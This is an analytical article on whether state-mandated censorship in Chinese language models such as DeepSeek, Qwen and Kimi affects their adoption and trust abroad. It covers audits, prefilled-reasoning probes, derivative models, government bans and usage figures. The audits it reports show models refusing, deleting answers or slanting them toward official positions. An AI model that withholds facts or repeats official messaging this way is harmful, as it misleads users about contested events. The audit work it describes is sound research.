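# Does censorship in Chinese AI models hurt their adoption and trust abroad?

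## What the content controls are and what tests of the models find

Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI coding tools, and people outside China now use them. Chinese law requires any such service open to the public in China to follow the Communist Party's line on politics. A user in Nairobi or Munich who asks about Taiwan may therefore get the Chinese government's answer, or no answer. It is hard to tell whether this reduces the models' use and trust abroad, because they are also cheap, capable, Chinese by origin and, in some forms, connected to servers in China. Any of those facts can attract or deter customers regardless of censorship.

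### What the rules require and whom they bind

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party's internet regulator, enforces the central rule, a set of interim measures on generative AI from 2023. The measures, as quoted in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, require AI services to "uphold core socialist values" and bar them from producing content "harming the nation's image" or "undermining national unity and social stability".

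Colville, Yang and colleagues describe what compliance involves in *Guided Intelligence*, a study by the China Media Project, an independent research group. Before a company opens a model to the Chinese public, it files the model with the CAC and hands over its guidelines for labelling and vetting training data, the questions it uses to provoke bad answers, and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that cut an answer short. CAC staff reportedly run their own tests. The rules also give the authorities access to training data and the model's parameters, according to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank.

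The CAC keeps its pass mark secret, but a standards committee under its authority published 31 criteria for a model's output in May 2025. Colville and colleagues also found sample test questions that appear to come from the committee. One is about how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan. Another, filed under incitement to subvert state power, is about how people put controversial works of art on public display. The topics extend well beyond the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, which journalists usually try first.

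The duty to file applies to services for the public in China. A German firm that runs a Chinese model for German customers does not have to file with the CAC. Its customers encounter the controls only if these come with the product, which depends on how the firm gets the model.

### Where a control sits, and what survives a download

Foreign users can access Chinese models in two ways. They can send text to a hosted service, which is an app, website or programming interface on the developer's servers. They can also use an open-weight model, which lets anyone download the weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's output), run the model on their own machines and train it further.

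Developers can control a model's content at three points. The first is the training data. A model learns by predicting text, so if the developer removes banned accounts of an event and keeps the state media's version, the model will reproduce the official version most readily. The second is later training, in which the developer rewards some answers and penalises others until the model refuses a question or answers it in the Foreign Ministry's phrases. The third is filtering, in which separate programs on the developer's servers check what users type and what the model writes, and block or delete some of it.

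Controls that the developer applies to the training data or in later training shape the model's weights, so they remain in a downloaded copy. The filters run only on the developer's servers. In DeepSeek's app, one control acted after the model had started responding, and users saw the app write out its reasoning on a forbidden subject, then stop, delete the text and say it could not answer. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer is unlikely to see this.

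A downloaded model is not necessarily less censored than the official service. ChinaFile reports that DeepSeek's censorship applies mainly to the official app and website, while Colville and colleagues found that some models follow the official line more closely when run elsewhere. Both can be right because they describe different kinds of censorship. Hard censorship, where the model or service refuses, returns an error or deletes its answer, often comes from filters. Soft censorship, where the model answers but evades, omits facts or repeats official positions, comes largely from the model's weights.

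Colville and colleagues put the same questions to two versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. One was the bare model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open-weight models, and the other was the chatbot on Moonshot's international website, which can search the internet. The bare model repeated government positions on Xinjiang, religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The chatbot gave balanced answers on some of the same subjects and cited Human Rights Watch. On others it began an answer that drew on foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. The researchers think web search explains the balanced answers, but they have not established this. If they are right, a developer who downloads the weights avoids the chatbot's filter but also loses the foreign sources.

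### The audit of DeepSeek-R1

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) measured both kinds of censorship in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. The researchers, at the University of Southern California, took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material that Chinese censors have suppressed. In February and March 2025, they sent each topic to DeepSeek-R1 through DeepSeek's own API. Nearly every prompt was entirely in Mandarin and asked the model to comment on "this social issue in China", followed by the topic. For a baseline, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, including the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and "Florida Man", and dropped the words "in China".

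R1 suits such a test because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers counted a case as hard censorship if they got neither reasoning nor answer. For everything else they computed a relevance score:

relevance = (prompt keywords in the answer ÷ prompt keywords in the reasoning) × 100

If the reasoning uses four of the prompt's keywords and the answer uses only one, the score is 25. The score is zero if the model reasons about the topic but uses none of the keywords in its answer, and the researchers also counted this as censorship.

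Twelve topics (1.9%) were hard-censored, with four returning the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight returning an empty reply. Another 72 (11.1%) received answers that scored zero on relevance. The baseline had no hard censorship and no zero scores. Rates were highest for the courts and police, politics and ideology, and history, and were zero for science and the environment. The zero-scoring answers mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action, which fits older research on what Chinese censors remove from social media.

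The refusals are clear, but the 11% figure is harder to interpret. An answer can discuss a subject without repeating its keywords, and there were only 20 baseline prompts. If the true baseline rate were also 11%, a set of 20 would still contain no cases about one time in ten. The baseline topics also have nothing to do with China, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a topic being sensitive from the effect of its being about China. The full distribution of relevance scores is better evidence, because scores were lower for sensitive topics than for the baseline by a margin that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.029 for general themes and 0.001 for specific events).

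They also tried to work out what R1 had left out. They gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the base model, treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given, and compared the words. R1's actual answers more often lacked "transparency", "fact" and "government", and more often contained "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. This is suggestive at best, because V3 may well have reviewed the reasoning as if it were a draft. Words a reviewer would use, such as "objective", "suggestion" and "improve", also rank high among the supposed omissions.

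### One prompt, its reasoning and its answer

R1's reasoning sometimes differs from its answer, but in an example from Alibaba's Qwen3 the two agree, and both are visibly slanted. Colville and colleagues asked a small Qwen3 model: "What is China's international reputation?" They wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves: a recollection of its fine-tuning about China, a statement that every answer must do the following, and the start of a numbered list.

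The model completed the list with instructions to keep the answer positive and constructive, focus on China's achievements, avoid negative or critical statements, give specific examples and write in English. Its reasoning then picked out the Belt and Road infrastructure programme, renewable energy, vaccines and poverty reduction, and included a reminder to leave out controversies. The answer began with the statement that the world increasingly views China positively, and its first example was climate policy.

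Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* overstated the finding by presenting the list as Qwen's "internal parameters". The researchers had told the model that it had rules about China, and a model will readily continue a list that someone else has started. The result is still worth taking seriously because the model responded differently about other countries. Axios reports that its response on the United States included a commitment to be "neutral and objective". The researchers' opening does not explain that difference, which points to something in the training.

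### What a Mandarin test says about users elsewhere

Most foreign users do not write in Mandarin, so the audit of R1 proves that the controls exist but does not show how often those users would encounter them. The best figures by language come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and listed censorship among the risks to developers and consumers. The evaluation measured how often a model's answers agreed with a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points.

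TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 echoed misleading talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2 to 3% for US models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the same evaluation found "4 times as many inaccurate and misleading" answers from DeepSeek as from the US models. That ratio is much closer to the Chinese results than to the English ones, where DeepSeek's rate was about double. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it agreed with about 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

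That evidence suggests that a Mandarin test overstates the censorship most foreigners see, but a benchmark on Taiwan points the other way. In February 2026, Ko (2026, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*) asked 17 models ten questions in traditional Chinese and in English, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who governs Taiwan?". To pass, an answer had to avoid Beijing's stock phrases, address the question, and acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. All six Chinese models failed, and Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both languages. Three of the other four Chinese models did slightly or markedly worse in English.

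| Test | Model | What the number counts | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechRepublic, on CAISI's evaluation | DeepSeek V3.1 | Answers echoing misleading talking points | 12% | 5% |
| CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Talking points the model agrees with | 26% | 7% |
| Ko | DeepSeek Chat | Answers that pass, out of ten | 5 | 1 |
| Ko | Qwen 2.5 72B | Answers that pass, out of ten | 3 | 2 |
| Ko | Kimi K2.5 | Answers that pass, out of ten | 2 | 1 |
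| Ko | MiniMax M2 | Answers that pass, out of ten | 5 | 6 |

A high number means more official messaging in CAISI's rows but less in Ko's. CAISI also enlarged its question set between the two tests, so its rows are not comparable with each other.

Ko suspects that developers deliberately tune English answers as propaganda for foreigners, but concedes that this is speculation. The sample is too small to support the claim. Only DeepSeek Chat's gap between languages is statistically significant, based on four questions that it passed in Chinese and failed in English, and an exact version of the same test gives a probability of 0.125, which is not significant. Ko, who sits in Taiwan's parliament, also scored the answers, with a second reviewer for doubtful cases. The standard is strict, and an answer that says only that Taiwan's status is disputed would fail. Nine of the eleven non-Chinese models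 also failed because they did not get full marks, and France's Mistral Large 3, with four in Chinese and three in English, scored below China's MiniMax M2. Still, no American model scored below five in either language, while five of the six Chinese models did in at least one.

The direction of the language effect seems to depend on the subject. Colville and colleagues found that Qwen3 aggressively defended Beijing's conduct in Xinjiang in English but cited criticism from Amnesty International in Thai and Hindi. An audit by the non-profit Policy Genome, described in an account published by the transatlantic affairs think tank CEPA, found that DeepSeek's answers on the war in Ukraine were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin claims. A single rate for "censorship abroad" would hide these differences between languages and subjects.

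There is also no clear trend over time. Remler writes that alignment with the Party deepens with every new model. Qwen3 fits that claim, since it refuses questions that Qwen2.5 answered. Kimi K2 Thinking fits less well, since CAISI found it about as censored in Chinese as a DeepSeek model from half a year earlier, and less censored in English. Official tests of models from the summer of 2026 provide little evidence on censorship. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, hacking and safeguards and has no section on political content, and the joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) focused on cyber skills.

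### Products built on Chinese models

Many people abroad will use a Chinese model under another name, in a product that a local company has fine-tuned. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, both Chinese originals and products built on them, with funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns. They asked each question in a new chat, and asked it three times when they had reason to doubt the first answer. None of the ten was completely free of official Chinese messaging.

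Small changes in wording led two foreign models built on Chinese ones to repeat Beijing's positions. Abeja, a Japanese company with state funding, builds on Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about the islands that Japan calls Senkaku, its model acknowledged Japanese control, but when the prompt also included the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it said they had been Chinese since ancient times. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, runs on DeepSeek's V3. It gave a balanced English answer about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", but when "its" had a stray apostrophe, it gave the Party's position. Fine-tuning had apparently changed the response to the question's usual wording without removing the earlier training.

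These tests show that the controls can pass into a derivative, a modified version of another model, without its customers knowing. They do not show how often this happens, because the researchers chose questions to find censored answers and report no rates. A typo that triggers a slogan about Taiwan is alarming to a foreign ministry but may never affect a shop's help desk. Developers can retrain a model to remove the controls, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1, though Colville and colleagues found traces left in every retrained model they examined. Some buyers add their own controls. For example, a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5 declined to discuss abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen.

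### Do the controls spoil non-political work?

Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago who works on free expression, argues in ChinaFile that most businesses should not ignore censorship in Chinese AI models, because it affects more than answers about Chinese politics. Wang says political censorship changes the material a model learns from, so falsehoods "can leak into non-political domains" and make the model less reliable in general.

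There is evidence that the controls also affect answers on subjects close to politics. Colville and colleagues report slanted answers on religion and public art. According to CEPA, Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha and got vague phrases and an unprompted line about China's support for peace. A publisher or a school would have reason to care about such answers.

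General benchmarks show no such damage in mathematics and code. In 2023 Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that censorship would keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT. By late 2025, in CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on competition mathematics problems, compared with 91.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5, although it trailed on software engineering by 56.2% to 63.0%. In July 2026 CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about level with an American model released six months before. A lag of that size more likely has other causes, such as US limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. Wang's claim could still hold in a narrower form, because a mathematics test contains no sensitive words and so cannot show whether including one in an ordinary request for code makes the answer worse.

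Many enthusiasts for Chinese models reply that Western models are restricted too. OpenAI's chatbots decline to recite copyrighted song lyrics and may refuse to summarise plots that involve suicide. X suspended Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after it accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. Wang calls the comparison a false equivalence because American restrictions mostly serve safety and can be debated publicly, at least in principle, while the Chinese state imposes its own and allows no appeal.

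Wang is right about where the rules come from, and that matters to anyone asking whom they are trusting. But a user who gets a refusal sees only the refusal, so someone who wants help with a novel may still find the American model more irritating than the Chinese one.

For a control to lose a Chinese model a customer abroad, the user first has to encounter it. That is likely for a journalist who asks about Xinjiang and unlikely for a programmer who asks in English for a sorting routine. The user then has to recognise the slant, which soft censorship makes difficult, and mind it. Finally, the control has to change the user's choice of model, which also depends on price, quality, fears about data and suspicion of anything Chinese.

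## Government bans and the reasons they give

A government that bans a Chinese model decides for all its staff at once, and it usually publishes a reason, which should show whether censorship influenced the ban. Some governments cite censorship, chiefly in Taiwan and New York State. Most governments that have acted against DeepSeek, the main target so far, objected instead that user data goes to China, where the state can demand it.

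| Authority | Date | What it barred, and for whom | Stated reason | Censorship or propaganda named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek's processing of data from people in Italy | Breaches of EU privacy law | No |
| Taiwan's digital ministry | 31 January 2025 | DeepSeek in government, public schools, state firms and critical infrastructure | Data transfers abroad and leaks | No |
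| Taiwan's premier | 3 February 2025 | DeepSeek in all government agencies | Information security, copyright, censorship, biased training data | Yes |
| Australia's government | 4 February 2025 | DeepSeek on government systems | Unacceptable security risk | No |
| South Korean ministries | February 2025 | DeepSeek on ministry devices | Security | No |
| New York's governor | 10 February 2025 | DeepSeek on state devices and networks | Surveillance, censorship, theft of data and technology | Yes |
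| Virginia's governor | 11 February 2025 | DeepSeek's apps on state devices and networks | Chinese state access to data, security flaws | No |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | 17 February 2025 | New downloads of the app, for everyone | Unclear data transfers, excessive collection | No |
| Berlin's data protection commissioner | 27 June 2025 | Asked Apple and Google to remove the app in Germany | Unlawful data transfers to China | No |
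| Czech government | 9 July 2025 | DeepSeek's products in the state administration | Chinese state access to data | No |
| Taiwan's digital ministry | 20 November 2025 | All Chinese AI applications in government agencies | Cybersecurity risks, propaganda | Yes |
| US Department of Homeland Security | 24 July 2026 | DeepSeek, and products built on it, in federal civilian agencies | Chinese state access to data, possible malware, app flaws | Not in its quoted list of risks |

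Some of these explanations are too short to reveal much. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the country's intelligence service had found an unacceptable risk, according to Fortune (2025). *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributed the early bans in Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea to concerns about how the app manages data. The later European decisions fit that explanation. Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because DeepSeek was sending Germans' data to China without the protection EU law requires. The Czech government acted on a warning from its cyber security agency.

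### Privacy orders in Italy and South Korea

Italy acted first. Acting on a complaint from the consumer group Altroconsumo, its data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek's two companies on 28 January 2025 what personal data they collected, on what legal basis and where they kept it. According to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, the companies replied that they did not operate in Italy, had withdrawn the app from the stores and did not fall under EU privacy law. The Garante rejected this, partly because Italians could still reach the service through its website.

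Two days after its first letter, the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) bases the order on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a regulator limit or ban processing. The Garante listed breaches of the articles on lawful grounds for processing, information owed to users, data security, appointing an EU representative and cooperating with the regulator.

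Besides data, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, initially wanted reassurance about bias and electoral interference, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. None of the breaches in the order involved either concern, and the GDPR would have been poorly suited to addressing them because it governs personal data and has no rule against slanted answers.

The order binds DeepSeek until the company fixes the problems, but it never blocked the service completely. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, reported that the app had gone from the stores but that installed copies and the website still worked. A second Italian regulator, the competition authority (AGCM), objected that DeepSeek gave users too little warning about false answers. It closed its case on 16 December 2025 by accepting the company's commitments, according to GALA's *Transparency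 of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The commitments include permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window (AGCM, 2026), although DeepSeek had earlier denied operating in Italy. The warnings are about "hallucinations", the errors that language models make up, and not about political slant.

South Korea's response was milder, stopping new downloads of DeepSeek's app in mid-February 2025 but leaving the website open. The country's privacy regulator had found that the app "lacked transparency about third-party data transfers" and might collect too much personal information, as quoted in GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. The app returned to stores on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy terms for Korean users.

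Censorship neither kept DeepSeek's app out of South Korea nor prevented its return. DeepSeek satisfied the regulator by changing how it handled data, and CAISI still found Party talking points in the company's models that September.

### Taiwan's changing explanation

Taiwan has more reason than any other government to care about the answers Chinese models give, because many of the models describe Taiwan as part of China. But its first explanation for banning DeepSeek from government agencies did not mention this. On 31 January 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs described DeepSeek as a Chinese product that raised concerns about cross-border transmission and leaks, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The ministry's *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* cites 2019 principles on products that endanger national cyber security as the legal basis.

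Three days later Premier Cho Jung-tai gave further reasons. According to the Taipei Times, a cabinet spokeswoman quoted him as naming possible copyright breaches, "ideological censorship" and bias in the training data. TVBS News' *Premier Cho cites security risks in AI service ban* (2025) covers the same announcement and mentions copyright and uploads to China, but not censorship. Censorship was one of several concerns Cho listed, and it was evidently not prominent enough for every newsroom to report.

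President Lai Ching-te gave censorship more weight on 5 February, at a meeting of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party. According to the party's record, he named censored training and restricted information first, then privacy. He had just heard a briefing on Chinese control of language models from Isabel Hou, then secretary-general of the Taiwan AI Academy. Hou warned that China would use AI services to influence values around the world.

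In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau published its inspection of five Chinese AI apps: DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao. The Taipei Times reported that the bureau checked each app against 15 indicators of security violations, such as collecting screenshots or demanding location data. The bureau found 11 of these in Tongyi and eight in DeepSeek, the fewest of the five. DeepSeek was the only one banned in the public sector at the time, so Taiwan had presumably singled it out because it was well known, not because it had been measured as riskier.

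The bureau also tested the apps' answers and found that they followed Beijing's line on Taiwan and the South China Sea and avoided words such as "democracy" and "human rights". It concluded that the Chinese government subjects the models to political censorship, but it called the transfer of personal data to China the primary concern. Three days later, Hou told legislators that government agencies could not use any Chinese AI application. The Taipei Times account of the decision mentions both the security risks and the propaganda.

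Taiwan's exemptions suggest that it worried more about data reaching China than about propaganda, and they are better evidence of its priorities than the order in which officials listed their concerns. Public universities and research institutes may use DeepSeek with approval, and the science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, advised them to download it to computers that hold no personal data. Downloading the model stops the flow of data to China but leaves the censorship in place, so a government that mainly feared propaganda would have had little reason to treat the downloaded model as the safe option. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister, likewise says in a transcript on Tang's website that the restriction applies to DeepSeek's web and app versions.

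### The US Homeland Security order

Several American agencies restricted DeepSeek long before the federal government issued a general rule. NASA and the Navy blocked it in early 2025. The Commerce Department told staff that a ban would help keep its information systems safe, according to an email quoted in ARPU's *US Commerce Department Bans China Based AI DeepSeek on Government Devices*.

The general rule is Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, which Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued on 24 July 2026. It became public on 19 October and appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the next day. According to the extracts in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order's legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the department exclude a supplier from federal purchasing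 after an interagency council recommends it.

The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove their products at once. They must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which includes software that American companies have built on a DeepSeek model. National security systems are exempt. Agencies had 60 days to ask the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for an exception if they had a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission. If the 60 days began in July, they ended almost four weeks before the public learned of the order, but the starting date is unclear from the notice.

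The first risk the department lists is that DeepSeek and its servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence agencies wide access to private infrastructure. The department also says that users give DeepSeek personal information when they open an account, and that prompts from officials or contractors "could produce actionable intelligence". It adds that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and that security researchers found critical flaws in the iPhone app.

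The parts of the list that Bot Mutiny quotes do not concern censorship or propaganda, although the department had material on the subject, including CAISI's evaluation. The order's footnotes also cite a report by the House select committee on China, which has published findings on DeepSeek's censorship.

The omission of censorship is more striking because the ban also covers third-party products. When an American company runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers, prompts don't have to go to China, and most of the listed risks disappear. Censorship in the weights would remain and could have justified the wider ban, but the department cited possible malware instead.

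In response, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning opposed "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and the politicising of technology and trade, and promised to protect the rights of Chinese companies (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*). Her quoted remarks did not address the claims about data, and there was no accusation of censorship for her to answer.

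### Where politicians name propaganda

Politicians have talked about censorship more freely outside formal ban orders. The House select committee's report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, from April 2025, accused DeepSeek of manipulating its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party. Taiwan's foreign ministry repeated the committee's claim that DeepSeek alters or suppresses its output on sensitive topics in 85% of cases, in a post reproduced in Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025). Qiu and colleagues counted about 13% of their sensitive topics as censored, so the rate depends on which questions a tester asks and what counts as suppression.

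Even the committee has not made propaganda its main accusation. Its report's subtitle is about spying, stealing and evading export controls. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the Homeland Security order and made the same three accusations, but did not mention propaganda. His bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would ban all AI models from a "foreign adversary" from federal systems, including Chinese models with no political slant.

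American states show the same split between politics and law. Written testimony to the Kansas Legislature (2025) put censorship first and disinformation second among the app's risks to users. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, promised to "safeguard against state-sponsored censorship" in a statement carried in Audacy's *'SERIOUS CONCERNS': Hochul issues ban on DeepSeek AI for NY gov devices*. According to StateScoop, her office linked DeepSeek to foreign "surveillance and censorship", but its two examples were harvesting user data and stealing technology secrets. Virginia's executive order rests on Chinese access to data and on technical flaws, including unencrypted transmission, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*.

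### What "security" covers

Judging by these documents, censorship played little part in the bans, but officials have to use the powers they have. The GDPR protects personal data, the American act concerns supply-chain risk, and Taiwan's principles concern cyber security. None of them offers an obvious way to ban a model for giving slanted answers, and Stanzione's questions about bias show that a regulator can raise the subject and then leave it out of the order. Officials could probably act without proving anything about censorship, so its omission is only weak evidence that they did not care about it.

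Others treat censorship and data access as two uses of the same power. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* (2025) says Chinese technology is risky because the Party can use it for "data collection and censorship efforts". Tang says Taiwan classed DeepSeek as risky, like TikTok, because the Chinese government can control it. On this view, an official who writes "security" may mean both, and a censored answer is a visible sign that the company obeys the state. Taiwan's security bureau likewise took the models' answers as evidence of government control.

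This is a plausible explanation of why officials distrust DeepSeek, but it explains less well what would change their decisions. If DeepSeek dropped its content controls but kept its servers in China, every risk that Homeland Security listed would remain, and so would the Italian and German objections. If a German company ran the same weights in Frankfurt, the objection about transfers to China would disappear even with the censorship still in place.

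Chinese origin also mattered before there were chatbots to test. Taiwan wrote its principles in 2019, and Texas banned DeepSeek together with Chinese social media apps. A US Senate bill, described in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, defines its target by ownership. It covers the DeepSeek app and any successor from High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, or from a company High Flyer owns. Censorship has probably made such measures easier to defend in public, but outside Taiwan there is little sign that it was needed to pass them.

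### What the bans do to the wider market

A ban on official devices may lose a developer very few users. The American order covers 102 agencies, but *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that there had been no public disclosure that any of them was using DeepSeek. The order does not cover private computers or personal use, according to *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026). Despite its warnings, Taiwan had not banned private use by November 2025 either, although Hou called removal from app stores an option.

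The indirect effects could be larger. A software company that sells to the US Treasury now has to know whether its products contain a DeepSeek model, and may find it simpler to drop the model for all customers than to maintain two versions. Bans can also spread by example. After South Korea's foreign and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek, other government bodies and some companies did the same, according to a Korean newspaper report cited in the Taipei Times.

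South Korea and Italy look like the best places to measure the effect on ordinary users, because their regulators acted against the public app, but simply comparing use before and after would be misleading. Both regulators acted within weeks of R1's release, when curiosity about it was at its peak and use might have fallen anyway. People who already had the app could keep it, and others could use the website, so a drop in downloads would overstate the loss of users. Both regulators also acted over privacy, so even an estimate without these problems would measure the effect of DeepSeek's data practices and leave the effect of its censorship unknown.

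## What counts of downloads, use and spending show

Chinese models gained users abroad quickly in 2025 and 2026, while their content controls stayed in place and more governments banned DeepSeek. Censorship clearly does not prevent a model from spreading. It may still reduce the number of users, but nobody knows how many the same models would have had without it. Published figures range from 0.1% of American businesses to 80% of start-ups, mostly because they measure different things.

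### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family overtook Meta's Llama, the previous favourite, in September 2025, and by March 2026 it accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

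This count treats any request for a model's files as a download. A test program that fetches a model every night adds about 30 downloads a month, while a company that fetches it once adds one, even if it serves the model to a million customers. This raises the counts of small models most, because they are cheap to run and handy for tests. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six rival developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. But among large models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the benchmark number of downloads for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 fell short of it.

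Researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere tried to remove automatic traffic by counting at most one download per user per day (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*). They included image and speech models as well as language models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%.

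These shares are low because the researchers credited 58% of downloads to individuals and online groups with no single country, some of whom repackage other developers' models. Of the remaining downloads, China's share is 40% and America's is 37%. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* reports that Hugging Face found similar shares, 41% and 36.5%, for February 2025 to February 2026.

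All these shares are based on the developer's country, not the user's. Some people who download Qwen are presumably in China, so the figures overstate adoption abroad by an unknown amount.

### Why developers build on Qwen

Derivatives are better evidence of adoption than downloads, because someone has to modify a model and publish the result. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, put the number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face at over 100,000 in March 2026. In August, Hugging Face counted 151,448, about half the 300,000 that Alibaba claimed, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. The latest figure, from Hugging Face's autumn survey, is more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

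Many derivatives are experiments that hardly anyone uses, and the count leaves out models that companies fine-tune and keep private. Still, Qwen's lead is too large to be explained by how derivatives are counted. Lambert and Brand counted only derivatives with more than five downloads, and found that Qwen's share of new ones rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

Developers have practical reasons to choose Qwen. It comes in many sizes, so a company can test an idea on a laptop and later move to a larger model in the same family. In its summer report, Hugging Face also credits steady releases and the Apache 2.0 licence, according to news.baeke.info (2026). That licence lets companies modify the models and sell what they make. Luong notes that Qwen supports 119 languages, which matters to developers whose customers do not use English.

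The weights cost nothing to download, and Chinese companies also charge little for hosted services. By Luong's figures, in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the two had the same overall score on a set of benchmarks. A developer who wants these advantages may accept the content controls or never notice them.

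### Tokens on OpenRouter

Token counts are a closer measure of actual use. Most public token counts come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one interface. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, analysed the records of more than 100 trillion tokens.

The study's best-known figure is that Chinese open-weight models reached nearly 30% of tokens on one platform in some weeks. Their average over the year was 13.0%. Gizmochina misreported the peak as almost 30% of worldwide usage.

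Use has since grown far beyond that peak. In the later rows below, the September figures come from *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and the November figures from *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), both published by the Chinese business news service Yicai Global.

| Period | Chinese share of OpenRouter tokens | Chinese models counted |
|---|---|---|
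| Lowest week, late 2024 | 1.2% | Open-weight models |
| Average week, November 2024 to November 2025 | 13.0% | Open-weight models |
| Highest weeks, 2025 | Nearly 30% | Open-weight models |
| 7 to 13 September 2026 | 48% | Those in Yicai's tally |
| 16 to 22 November 2026 | 53% | Six of the nine most used models |

The two recent figures are for single weeks, not yearly averages, and the November share leaves out less popular Chinese models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 alone handled about 65 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the November week. The other five Chinese models handled 32% of the rest. By early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed that weekly use of V4.1 Flash 1017 had dropped 28%, so a national share that depends heavily on one model can change quickly.

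Token counts also exaggerate the commercial success of cheap models, because a customer who pays a tenth of the price per token can use ten times as many for the same money. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of OpenRouter customers' spending on coding, the largest category. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

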